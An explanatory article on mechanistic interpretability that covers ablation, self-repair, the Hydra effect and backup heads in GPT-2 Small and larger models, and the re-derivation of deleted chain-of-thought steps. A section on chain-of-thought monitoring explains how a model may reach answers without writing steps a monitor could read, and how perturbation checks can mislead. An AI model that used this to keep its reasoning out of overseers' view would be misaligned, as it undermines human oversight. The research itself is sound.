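# Self-repair and re-derivation when parts of a model's reasoning are deleted

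## What does deleting part of a model's reasoning measure, and how can compensation mislead?

Ablation means removing one part of a system to find out what it does. In research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the part may be a component of the network, whose output the researcher replaces with some other value, or a piece of the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. If the answer changes a lot, the part mattered. If the answer hardly changes, the part may still have mattered, because the model can compensate for its loss.

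That conclusion can be wrong because the rest of the model can make up for the loss, which is called compensation. In self-repair, later components of the network change their output during the same computation and restore some of what the ablation removed. In re-derivation, the model works out the deleted content again, either in later text or without writing it out. Both make the measured effect smaller than the deleted part's original contribution.

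### From text to a prediction

A language model predicts how a text continues. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers refines.

Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which keeps a running sum, the residual stream, at each token position. The sum starts as the token's own list of numbers, and each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this description and compares the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all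 later layers unless one of them deletes it.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head working at the end of a sentence may copy in a name from the beginning. Heads can draw only on the current and earlier positions, and those within a layer run in parallel, each adding its output independently. MLP layers work on one position at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that researchers often treat MLP layers as the place where more abstract processing happens. Each MLP layer consists of thousands of small units called neurons. GPT-2 Small, an old, small model on which much of this research relies, has 3,072 per layer.

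After the last layer, the model multiplies the final sum by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually subtract each run's average logit before they compare runs.

Before the unembedding, normalization divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. As long as that number stays fixed, the logit of any token is a sum with one term for the original token and one for each head and each MLP layer, so a researcher can read off how much a single head contributed. But an ablation can change the size of the stream, which changes the divisor and rescales all the other terms.

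### Chains of thought and sampling

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it yields one new token. The model usually picks this token at random according to the probabilities it computed, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. It then adds the token to its input and runs again to produce the next one. Because the picks are random, the same prompt can lead to many different texts.

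A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model ten hard mathematics problems, chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. Its responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

The written reasoning contributes to the model's answer, at least on hard problems. Within a forward pass, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token, which the model reads on its next pass. So the model has to use the text as working memory when a problem needs a long enough series of dependent steps, but not when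 the series is short.

A model generates its reasoning by random sampling, so one chain is only one sample. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a reasoning model defines a distribution over many possible chains, and that claims about causes should rest on that distribution. Researchers therefore stop a chain at some point, sample many continuations (called rollouts) to a final answer, and count how often each answer occurs. Bogdan and colleagues used 100 rollouts per sentence.

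### What goes into the gap

Removing a component from a running network is less simple than it sounds. The later layers expect numbers, and a transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) puts it. Something has to go into the gap. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a sample of inputs.
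- Resample ablation puts in the output that the component gives on a different input. Researchers usually repeat this with several inputs and average the effects.

Zero ablation is the easiest to implement, but zero is an arbitrary value, and the component may never output anything like it in normal use. Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its usual state, but they also delete less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they remove the information that varies across the sample of inputs and preserve what is constant. Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the replacement output comes from a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A head that signals "a city name comes next" will still signal it, and only the information about which city will be lost.

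The replacement value also determines how strong the ablation is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all the methods on one scale, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. On this scale, +1 is the component's normal value, 0 is the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, and −1 is its value on the opposite prompt. Take an invented neuron that outputs 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one. Setting its output to zero on the true statement gives −1, which reverses the signal. Doing the same on the false statement gives +1, because the output was already zero. A null result on the false statement would therefore show only that the ablation had removed nothing, and it is worth ruling that out first.

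The choice of replacement sometimes hardly matters. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the components necessary for a prediction, the three replacements agreed to within seven points on which predictions changed.

A researcher who deletes a sentence from a chain of thought must decide what happens to the sentences after it. The researcher can leave them unchanged, have the model write a new continuation from the cut, or make the model answer immediately, which is called forced answering. These three experiments can give different results for the same deleted sentence.

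### Direct, indirect and total effect

The vocabulary for measuring such experiments comes from statistics. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) traces direct and indirect effects to Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001). Let Y be the logit of the correct next token and Z the output of the component under study, with normal value z and replacement z′. Let M stand for all the other components, with normal values m, and let m′ be the values they take once the ablation has worked its way through the network. Then, following the definitions that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) give in *The Hydra Effect*:

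total effect = Y(Z = z′, M free to respond) − Y(Z = z)

direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z)

indirect effect = Y(Z = z, M = m′) − Y(Z = z)

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. A researcher can compute the direct effect without ablation by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding. If the final normalization stays fixed, the logit is a sum, so the total effect exactly equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect.

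Papers differ in what they mean by "direct effect" and "indirect effect." Papers on self-repair generally use "direct effect" for the contribution itself, such as the +0.5 that a head adds to a logit, and the formula above then gives the change in that contribution. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early application to gender bias in language models, the cause under study is an edit to the input, and the component lies between that edit and the output. There, "indirect effect" means the part of the edit's effect that passes through the component, and "direct effect" means the part that bypasses it.

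McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a component takes away its contribution and may also break later components that relied on it. This result underlies what they named the Hydra effect.

### A head that adds 0.5

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by subtraction:

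self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

In their example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. The researcher resample ablates the head, replacing its output with one from an unrelated text. The head's new contribution is close to zero, so its direct effect changes by about −0.5. If nothing else in the network responded, the logit would also drop by 0.5, but it drops by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning that the rest of the network has made up for three fifths of the head's contribution.

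Suppose the correct token had a 50% probability before the ablation and no other logit changes. A drop of 0.5 in its logit would lower that probability to about 38%, but a drop of 0.2 lowers it only to 45%. A researcher who looks only at the outcome will therefore underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

For the same head, other outcomes would read as follows.

| Change in the correct logit | Self-repair | Reading |
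|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | nothing compensated |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | partial compensation |
| 0 | 0.5 | full compensation |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | overcorrection: the prediction improves |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | later components got worse |

Rushing and Nanda classify the last case as downstream breakage, not self-repair. The sign of self-repair is reversed for a head that pushes against the correct token. If the head's direct effect is −0.5 and ablating it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and here the negative value does indicate compensation.

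The formula can miss self-repair when the ablated component affects the logits almost entirely through later components that use its output. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers has a large total effect and almost no direct effect. If another component supplied the same intermediate information, both terms of the subtraction would be near zero, and so would the measured self-repair. The formula also gives only the amount of self-repair, not its cause. The 0.3 may come from a component that increased its output, from one that had been cancelling part of the head's output and now had less to cancel, or from the change in normalization.

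### A line that says 408

Here is the same thing in text. A model is asked how many seats stay empty in a theatre with 17 rows of 24 seats when 380 people hold tickets. Its chain of thought reads "There are 17 rows of 24 seats. 17 × 24 = 408. 408 − 380 = 28." The answer is 28.

Suppose a researcher cuts the chain just before the multiplication and lets the model continue. In every rollout, the model writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408, then subtracts and answers 28. Counting changed answers gives the deleted line an importance of zero, even though every run used 408 to reach 28. Macar and colleagues describe this pattern in real chains, where a removed sentence reappears later, and observe that existing methods for scoring the importance of steps often miss it.

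Deleting a sentence of reasoning closely resembles ablating an attention head, but there are two differences. Inside a forward pass, only components after the ablated one can respond, so compensation requires a later component that can do the same job. In text, the whole network runs again for each new token, so the same heads and neurons that produced "408" the first time can produce it again, without any backup. The second difference is that the head's contribution of 0.5 could be measured before the deletion, and the shortfall of 0.3 then showed that something had compensated. Without such a measurement for a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues class the effect they get by resampling as a total effect, and to approach the direct effect they have to block later tokens from attending to the sentence.

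Forced answering would give a different result for the same line. If the model were stopped before the multiplication and made to answer at once, it would have to multiply and subtract within the few forward passes that produce the answer. The line would look essential if the model failed and useless if it succeeded, although in the latter case the model may well have used the written figure in the ordinary run. Bogdan and colleagues also point out that when the model reliably writes a necessary sentence late in the chain, forced answers will be poor at every point before it, so the method can't show which earlier steps matter.

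### Four readings of a small effect

A deletion that changes little is compatible with four different facts about the model.

If deleting a part has no effect, the model may never have used it. A chain of thought can include an idle remark about the theatre, and an attention head that matters in computer code may contribute nothing to a sentence about Rome. This tends to be the first interpretation people adopt.

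The deleted content may also already exist elsewhere, in which case no part of the model has to react to the deletion. If a researcher deletes "17 × 24 = 408" but leaves "408 − 380 = 28", the product is still in the text. Inside the network, two attention heads may write the same information into the residual stream when one would be enough.

A deletion may also have little effect because another part of the model takes over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small. The prompt ends "John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary", the other person in the story. Three attention heads help write the name. Ablating all three changes the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the later components that seem to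 switch on were already opposing the ablated one in the intact model, and that the deletion merely releases this opposition. Both accounts fit the same observed output, in which the behaviour largely survives.

Finally, the model may have worked out the deleted content again, as with the 408. It can do this in writing, where readers can find the repeated step, or within its forward passes, which leaves no trace in the text.

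Deleting components one at a time cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same derivatives and the same ablation effect of zero. They differ only after the primary component is deleted. Single deletions therefore underestimate the importance of both the primary, because the backup compensates for its loss, and the backup, because it is inactive while the primary is intact.

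Measures of redundancy in text have a similar ambiguity. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) takes chains that end in a correct answer, forces the model to answer after each step, and finds the earliest step at which the forced answer is right. Everything after that step counts as redundant. This definition is sensible for someone who wants shorter chains, but it is less informative about whether the model used the later steps. If a model can multiply 17 by 24 without writing out the work, the written product may count as redundant even in runs where the model later copied it from the text.

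### Why it matters which one it is

Researchers often use ablation to find a circuit, the set of components that together produce some behaviour. They leave out any component that can be removed without much damage, so compensation can make them leave out components that matter. Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component is if it has a high direct effect but the network repairs its loss perfectly. Philosophers of causation face the same puzzle in cases of preemption. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about the practical consequences, because importance is very unevenly distributed among components and repair is usually partial. An important head will therefore tend to stand out even if ablation shows only a fraction of its effect, and the errors should fall mostly on borderline components. This is less reassuring for narrow tasks, where they concede that repair can be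 complete.

The stakes are more practical for written reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues want developers to monitor with an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of intended misbehaviour. This helps only if the text is related to what the model does. One check they suggest is to perturb the chain and see whether the output changes. They write that a low rate of change could indicate that the reasoning is more confabulated or performative. The theatre problem shows how that inference can fail, because deleting the multiplication changed no answers even though the multiplication was not performative.

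How the model recovers also matters for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model has to reason in writing from tasks on which it only tends to. If the model writes the multiplication out again each time someone deletes it, a monitor still has something to read. If it gets to 28 without writing the product anywhere, the written step was optional for that task, and the model could have left it out when a monitor needed to see it. The experiment records an unchanged answer in both cases.

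## How was compensation inside a network discovered, and how large is it?

Researchers came across compensation while checking an otherwise finished explanation for gaps. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues wanted to describe which attention heads GPT-2 Small uses to perform one simple language task, and how. When they removed the three heads that appeared to produce the answer, the model still answered almost as well as before. A year later, a team at Google DeepMind reported a similar response in a model more than fifty times larger.

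### Mary, John and the name movers

The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

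To find the heads that write the answer, they developed a technique called path patching. They ran the model on the Mary sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, only where that output enters the final sum. All other heads kept their normal outputs. The MLP layers in between could still respond to the change, so the result is close to the head's direct effect but not identical.

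Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out (the first number is the layer). At the end of the sentence they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Heads in earlier layers detect that "John" occurs twice and make the name movers attend less to it. Two other late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called these negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the prediction, which would lower the loss from confident mistakes.

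This circuit had several copies of most kinds of head. Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once to see whether they had overlooked any others. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching in the ablated model and found that heads with small effects before the ablation had become the main contributors. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers", though they acknowledge that the cutoff was arbitrary. The label describes what happened to the heads after the ablation better than it describes a shared function. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

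The negative name movers also changed. They pushed less strongly against "Mary", and head 10.7 began to push in favour of it. Wang and colleagues could not explain why or how this happened, though they suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. They also left open whether anything similar happened outside this task.

The discovery changed how the researchers evaluated their circuit. Their usual test, faithfulness, measures whether the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model. A version of the circuit with no backup heads passed easily, because the backups do little in the intact model. The researchers therefore added a second test, completeness, which measures whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. Their full circuit of 26 heads, including the backups, did well when they removed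 random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Evidently, the eight backups did not account for all of the model's compensation.

### The same heads, measured again in 2026

Gong and colleagues returned to the circuit with more detailed measurements. They used a single sentence template and replaced head outputs with zeros, so their figures differ somewhat from the originals. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. They also recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin:

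| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The columns don't add up to the margin because MLP layers and the original token also contribute.)

Ablating the name movers removed their contribution of 2.52 to the margin, but the margin fell by only 0.28, so compensation made up for almost nine tenths of the loss. The backups account for about half of this compensation, with a gain of 1.11, and the other heads gained slightly more, 1.17. These other heads include the two negative name movers, whose opposition Wang and colleagues had already seen weaken.

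Removing heads one at a time greatly understates their importance here. The individual effects of the three name movers add up to 0.30, about an eighth of their direct contribution, and those of the eight backups add up to 0.37. Removing all eleven heads together has an effect of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the 0.67 expected if the two groups did separate jobs. The excess appears because each group can partly compensate for the loss of the other, and the joint ablation removes both. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect is roughly the sum of the individual effects.

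Even then, about half of the original margin survives, and the model still scores the right name higher in 71% of the prompts. Other parts of the network can also do some of this work, which fits the earlier failure of the completeness test.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that the ablation activates, but one of their measurements suggests a more gradual response. When they turned down the name movers in four equal steps, each step increased the size of the backups' output by just under 4% of its normal value. This nearly linear increase fits the rival account of Ahmad and colleagues, in which the response is already present before the ablation. When Ahmad and colleagues tested the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also responded nearly linearly, and all seven moved in the direction that offsets the change. The backup data are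 averages over eight heads and could hide thresholds in individual heads, so they aren't enough to show which account is right.

### The Hydra experiment

Wang and colleagues had studied one task in a small model. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered compensation while trying to automate ablation studies in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot explain compensation in general.

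They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt names the baseball player Honus Wagner and continues "professionally plays the sport of". They measured the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability. Each ablation covered a whole attention layer or a whole MLP layer, but only at the last position of the prompt. They used resample ablation, which replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts from the collection.

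They first compared each layer's direct effect with the total effect of ablating it. The direct effect was usually larger, and the two were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out where the difference came from, they recorded the direct effect of every layer before and after each ablation. The ablated layer's direct effect drops to about zero. Any other change must come from later layers, because only they can respond to the ablation.

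In one example from "The Hydra Effect", attention layer 20 contributed much more than before after attention layer 18 was ablated, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The comparison is loose, as the paper acknowledges, because the model usually ends up somewhat worse after the ablation.

Several later MLP layers responded differently. They lowered the logit of the likely token in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues interpret this as erasure, in which these layers normally cancel part of what attention layers write, and so cancel less when attention layers write less.

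### Replacement and erasure

The two responses can produce the same ablation result, and McGrath and colleagues built a toy model to show this. Let u be the input and x the output of an early component, with x = u in the intact model. A later component adds f, so the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

A researcher ablates the early component by setting x to 0. For which f does the output stay the same? There are two simple answers:

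- Erasure: f = −x. The later component cancels everything the early one writes. The output is zero before the ablation and zero after it.
- Replacement: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. The later component is silent until the early one fails, and then supplies the missing value. The output is u before and after.

Under both erasure and replacement, the early component has a direct effect, but ablating it has no total effect. Before ablation, the component's output made up the whole final result in the replacement case but never reached it in the erasure case.

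Compensation in real networks is usually partial. Suppose the early component adds 1 to a logit, and the later component offsets 70% of the loss when the early one is deleted.

| | Later component, intact | Later component, after ablation | Output, intact | Output, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial erasure | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Partial replacement | 0 | +0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

The logit falls by 0.3 in both cases, so comparing it with the direct effect of 1 gives 70% compensation either way. That 0.3 accurately measures the early component's net contribution to the output under erasure, but is far too low under replacement. The two cases differ in what the later component contributes in the intact model, which is why McGrath and colleagues needed the layer-by-layer record.

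Some components fit neither pattern. Head 10.7 in the IOI circuit pushed against "Mary" before the ablation and towards it afterwards, so it stopped cancelling support for "Mary" and began to replace the support that the ablation removed.

### How much comes back, and from which layers

To measure the response over the whole dataset, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect in all later layers. For an ablation of attention layer m in a model with L layers, the compensatory effect is

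CE(m) = Σ ΔDE(attention layer l) for l = m+1 to L, plus Σ ΔDE(MLP layer l) for l = m to L

ΔDE(layer) = direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it

The second sum starts at m because the MLP layer paired with the ablated attention layer counts as downstream of it. If the final normalization stays fixed, CE equals self-repair as Rushing and Nanda later defined it.

They then compared CE with the direct effect of the ablated layer across the 1,209 prompts. In the middle of the network, the two were closely related. The more a layer had contributed to a prediction, the more the later layers made up for its loss. The relation was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. This figure measures how well the direct effect predicts CE, not how much of the loss the model recovered.

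The slope of the line, which indicates how much was recovered, was below one for every layer after layer 13, so compensation there was incomplete on average. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An attention layer that directly added 1.0 would then appear to add only about 0.3 in an ordinary ablation. In the IOI circuit, with its narrow task and well-matched heads, the corresponding loss was only about a ninth.

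The pattern did not hold at either end of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect, so there was little to compare CE with. The last few layers have hardly any layers after them that could compensate.

The kind of response also changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, much of the compensation came from other attention layers. By layer 22, the MLP layers predicted the compensation better, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers that reduced their erasure. The study's best-known number, 92%, comes from layer 23, where other attention layers did little to replace the missing one. The paper sometimes attributes the 92% to the Hydra effect, but its own breakdown shows that most of it is reduced erasure.

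Part of the 70% reflects contributions that an ablation underestimates, and part reflects contributions that the intact model was already cancelling. McGrath and colleagues don't give a single figure for the split. They also could not tell whether attention layer 20 restored only the logit or also the other information that layer 18 would have supplied to the rest of the network. Because they worked with whole layers, they left open which heads were responsible and whether the same heads would compensate on other prompts.

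### Replications in newer models

Rushing and Nanda soon extended the measurements to single heads on ordinary text. Since 2025, several studies have found related behaviour in newer models, but few have closely repeated either of the original experiments. Most examine a different kind of component or use a different measure, so there is no updated version of the 70% figure.

The most direct evidence at the level of small components comes from Ahmad and colleagues, who had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the signal in these neurons and measured the response of 81 later components. Of these, 52 shifted against the change, 16 shifted with it, and 13 showed no reliable response. The featured neuron in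 each model went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, much as head 10.7 had done in GPT-2 Small. The result is consistent across four model families, but it doesn't show how common such components are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 for having weights that visibly promote or suppress words for "true" and "false".

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied repair involving attention heads that copy from earlier text, using the older open model families Pythia and OPT, with a separate replication in Llama. As ten of these retrieval heads were removed one after another in Pythia-410M, backup heads responded more and more strongly, while the heads that normally suppress copying lost almost all of their effect. Both changes also happened together in the IOI result. The amounts removed differ between models, so the experiment can't show whether newer or larger models compensate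 more.

The evidence is more mixed for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compared the five strongest induction heads in each model with the larger community of heads around them. Removing only the five had effects of 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large, which the paper treats as extreme cases of compensation. In four other models, the five heads mattered on their own. The separate effects of removing the five and removing the rest of the community added up to well over the effect of removing the whole community. This is the opposite of the IOI pattern, and would be expected if the two groups depended on each other, so that losing either one disrupted the same work.

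Gong and colleagues also tested induction in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten other heads whose importance grew most after those four were removed. In every model this did more damage than removing the four with ten random heads, from about twice as much in the smallest model to 22 times as much in Qwen. But when they used a stricter comparison, replacing the random heads with each model's next-strongest induction heads, removing the selected heads did more damage in only five of the eight models, so some of the selected heads may simply have been induction heads that were already active.

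In newer models, the best evidence about whole layers concerns erasure. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. Cosine similarity is 1 for two outputs that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous layer added. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.

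The finding makes erasure look more common than it did in the Hydra study, since it occurs in intact models and on nearly every token. If a researcher ablates one of these layers, the next layer has less to correct, so the damage will be smaller than the layer's output alone would suggest. However, the Hydra study found erasure mainly in late MLP layers and measured it on one logit, while the newer effect involves both attention and MLP layers and is strongest in the first two thirds of the network. The newer effect is also absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models, so a separate mechanism probably weakens the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small.

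The evidence for reasoning models is limited. No published study appears to have repeated the Hydra protocol on one, recording direct effects before and after each ablation. Existing tests measure accuracy instead. Bogdan and colleagues removed some of a reasoning model's 1,920 attention heads and had it solve mathematics problems. Removing 128 heads did not significantly change accuracy, and removing 256 lowered it only slightly. Removing 512 lowered it to 37% when the heads were random and to 28% when they were receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few important sentences.

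*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports a pilot test on a much smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Mean-ablating five heads linked to reasoning lowered its score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five comparison heads.

The first of these models tolerates the loss of many heads, but accuracy alone can't show whether those heads were irrelevant to the problems or later heads compensated for them within each forward pass. A reasoning model can also recover over later passes, which GPT-2 Small couldn't do in the IOI task because it had to produce the name in a single pass. If an ablation causes an error in one line of the chain of thought, the model can correct it several lines later, and the problem still counts as solved.

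## What inside the network does the compensating?

The IOI experiments covered a single task, and the Hydra study removed whole layers on one kind of factual prompt. Rushing and Nanda asked whether a network also compensates for the loss of a single attention head on ordinary text, and which parts respond. Their study, along with work on one unusual head in GPT-2 Small, suggests several mechanisms, one of which involves no later head or neuron. In 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that the later heads and neurons that respond all follow one simple rule.

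### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ran their main experiment on Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, using a million tokens from its training dataset, The Pile. They resample-ablated each head in turn and compared the average change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. The same thing happened in other Pythia models, in GPT-2 and in Llama-7B, mainly in the later layers.

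Most heads contribute substantially on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text mostly reflects tokens where the head did little. When comparing models, Rushing and Nanda therefore used only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

Self-repair was partial on average and very uneven. Ablating one head in Pythia-410M across 5,000 tokens lowered the correct logit by the full direct effect on some tokens, barely changed it on others, and raised it on a few. Head 20.14 in the same model often had a substantial direct effect, but that effect did not predict the change in the logit at all. Removing heads instead of whole layers did not give the cleaner results the researchers had hoped for. They concluded that no rule of the form "late heads recover 70%" fits the data, and that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

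### Rescaling by the final normalization

Some of the repaired heads are in the last layer of a Pythia model. Pythia models run the attention heads and MLP neurons of each layer in parallel, so no later head or neuron can respond when a last-layer head is deleted. That leaves only the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's size.

Let r be the final residual stream and L the direction in the unembedding that belongs to the correct token, so that the logit is (r · L)/S. The ablation changes the head's output by ΔH and the divisor from S to S′. The new logit is then ((r + ΔH) · L)/S′. If ΔDE stands for the change in the head's direct effect at the old scale, (ΔH · L)/S, the logit changes by

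Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Subtracting ΔDE from both sides leaves the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

The bracket on the right is the logit that would remain without any rescaling. It is usually large compared with one head's contribution, so a small change in the divisor can offset much of the loss. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it shrinks the stream by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02, then the rescaling adds 0.02 × 14.5 = 0.29, and the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

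The stream tends to shrink because a head that strongly promotes a token usually writes in much the same direction as other components that promote it. Removing the head's output shortens the sum, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head mattered most. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head could even raise the correct logit, although that head had been contributing positively to it.

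Rescaling restores the correct token's logit more than it restores the prediction, because it multiplies all logits by the same factor. Suppose a rival token in the example has a logit of 14, and the head adds nothing to it. Removing the head narrows the correct token's lead from 1 to 0.5, and rescaling widens it only to 0.51. With a ratio of 1.02, rescaling would add 0.2 to the lead only if the rival were 10 logits behind.

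Rushing and Nanda estimated how much normalization contributes in general by adding up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers, then attributing the rest of the self-repair to rescaling. This remainder was around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect, averaged over the selected tokens and across many layers.

They treat the figure as a rough indication. The ratio takes extreme values on individual tokens, so they capped it between 0 and 100% before averaging, and an average of 30% could also mean that rescaling more than made up for the head on 30% of the tokens. The figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although their paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair. If all mechanisms together recovered 60% of the direct effect and rescaling recovered 30%, rescaling would account for half of the repair.

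### Erasure neurons

In partial erasure, a later component cancels some of what an early one adds to a logit. If the early component adds x and the later one subtracts 0.7x, deleting the early component's output also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x instead of x. The 0.7x difference counts as self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. This requires that the early component causes the later one to subtract. If a third component triggered both, removing the first would leave the subtraction in place.

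McGrath and colleagues observed erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, found the neuron that compensated most. That neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised it. After the ablation, the neuron lowered the logit less.

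The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. After head 30.8 was ablated, the single neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. This suggests that a few neurons account for much of the repair, but picking the top neuron after the fact exaggerates the concentration. Many neurons shift slightly in either direction, so the largest helpful shifts can add up to more than the whole layer's repair, with unhelpful shifts in other neurons cancelling the excess. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in a final layer make such small shifts.

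The neurons involved also vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens, so a researcher can't identify one set of erasure neurons and correct for it on every text. In Llama-7B, typically only the top compensator was an erasure neuron. The next ones had usually supported the correct token already, so they presumably increased their support.

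### Copy suppression

Attention heads can erase too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that on ordinary text, head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, mostly prevents the model from repeating words. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

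Much of McDougall and colleagues' evidence comes from the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96%, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other token. They then removed everything the head does apart from copy suppression, and the reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions.

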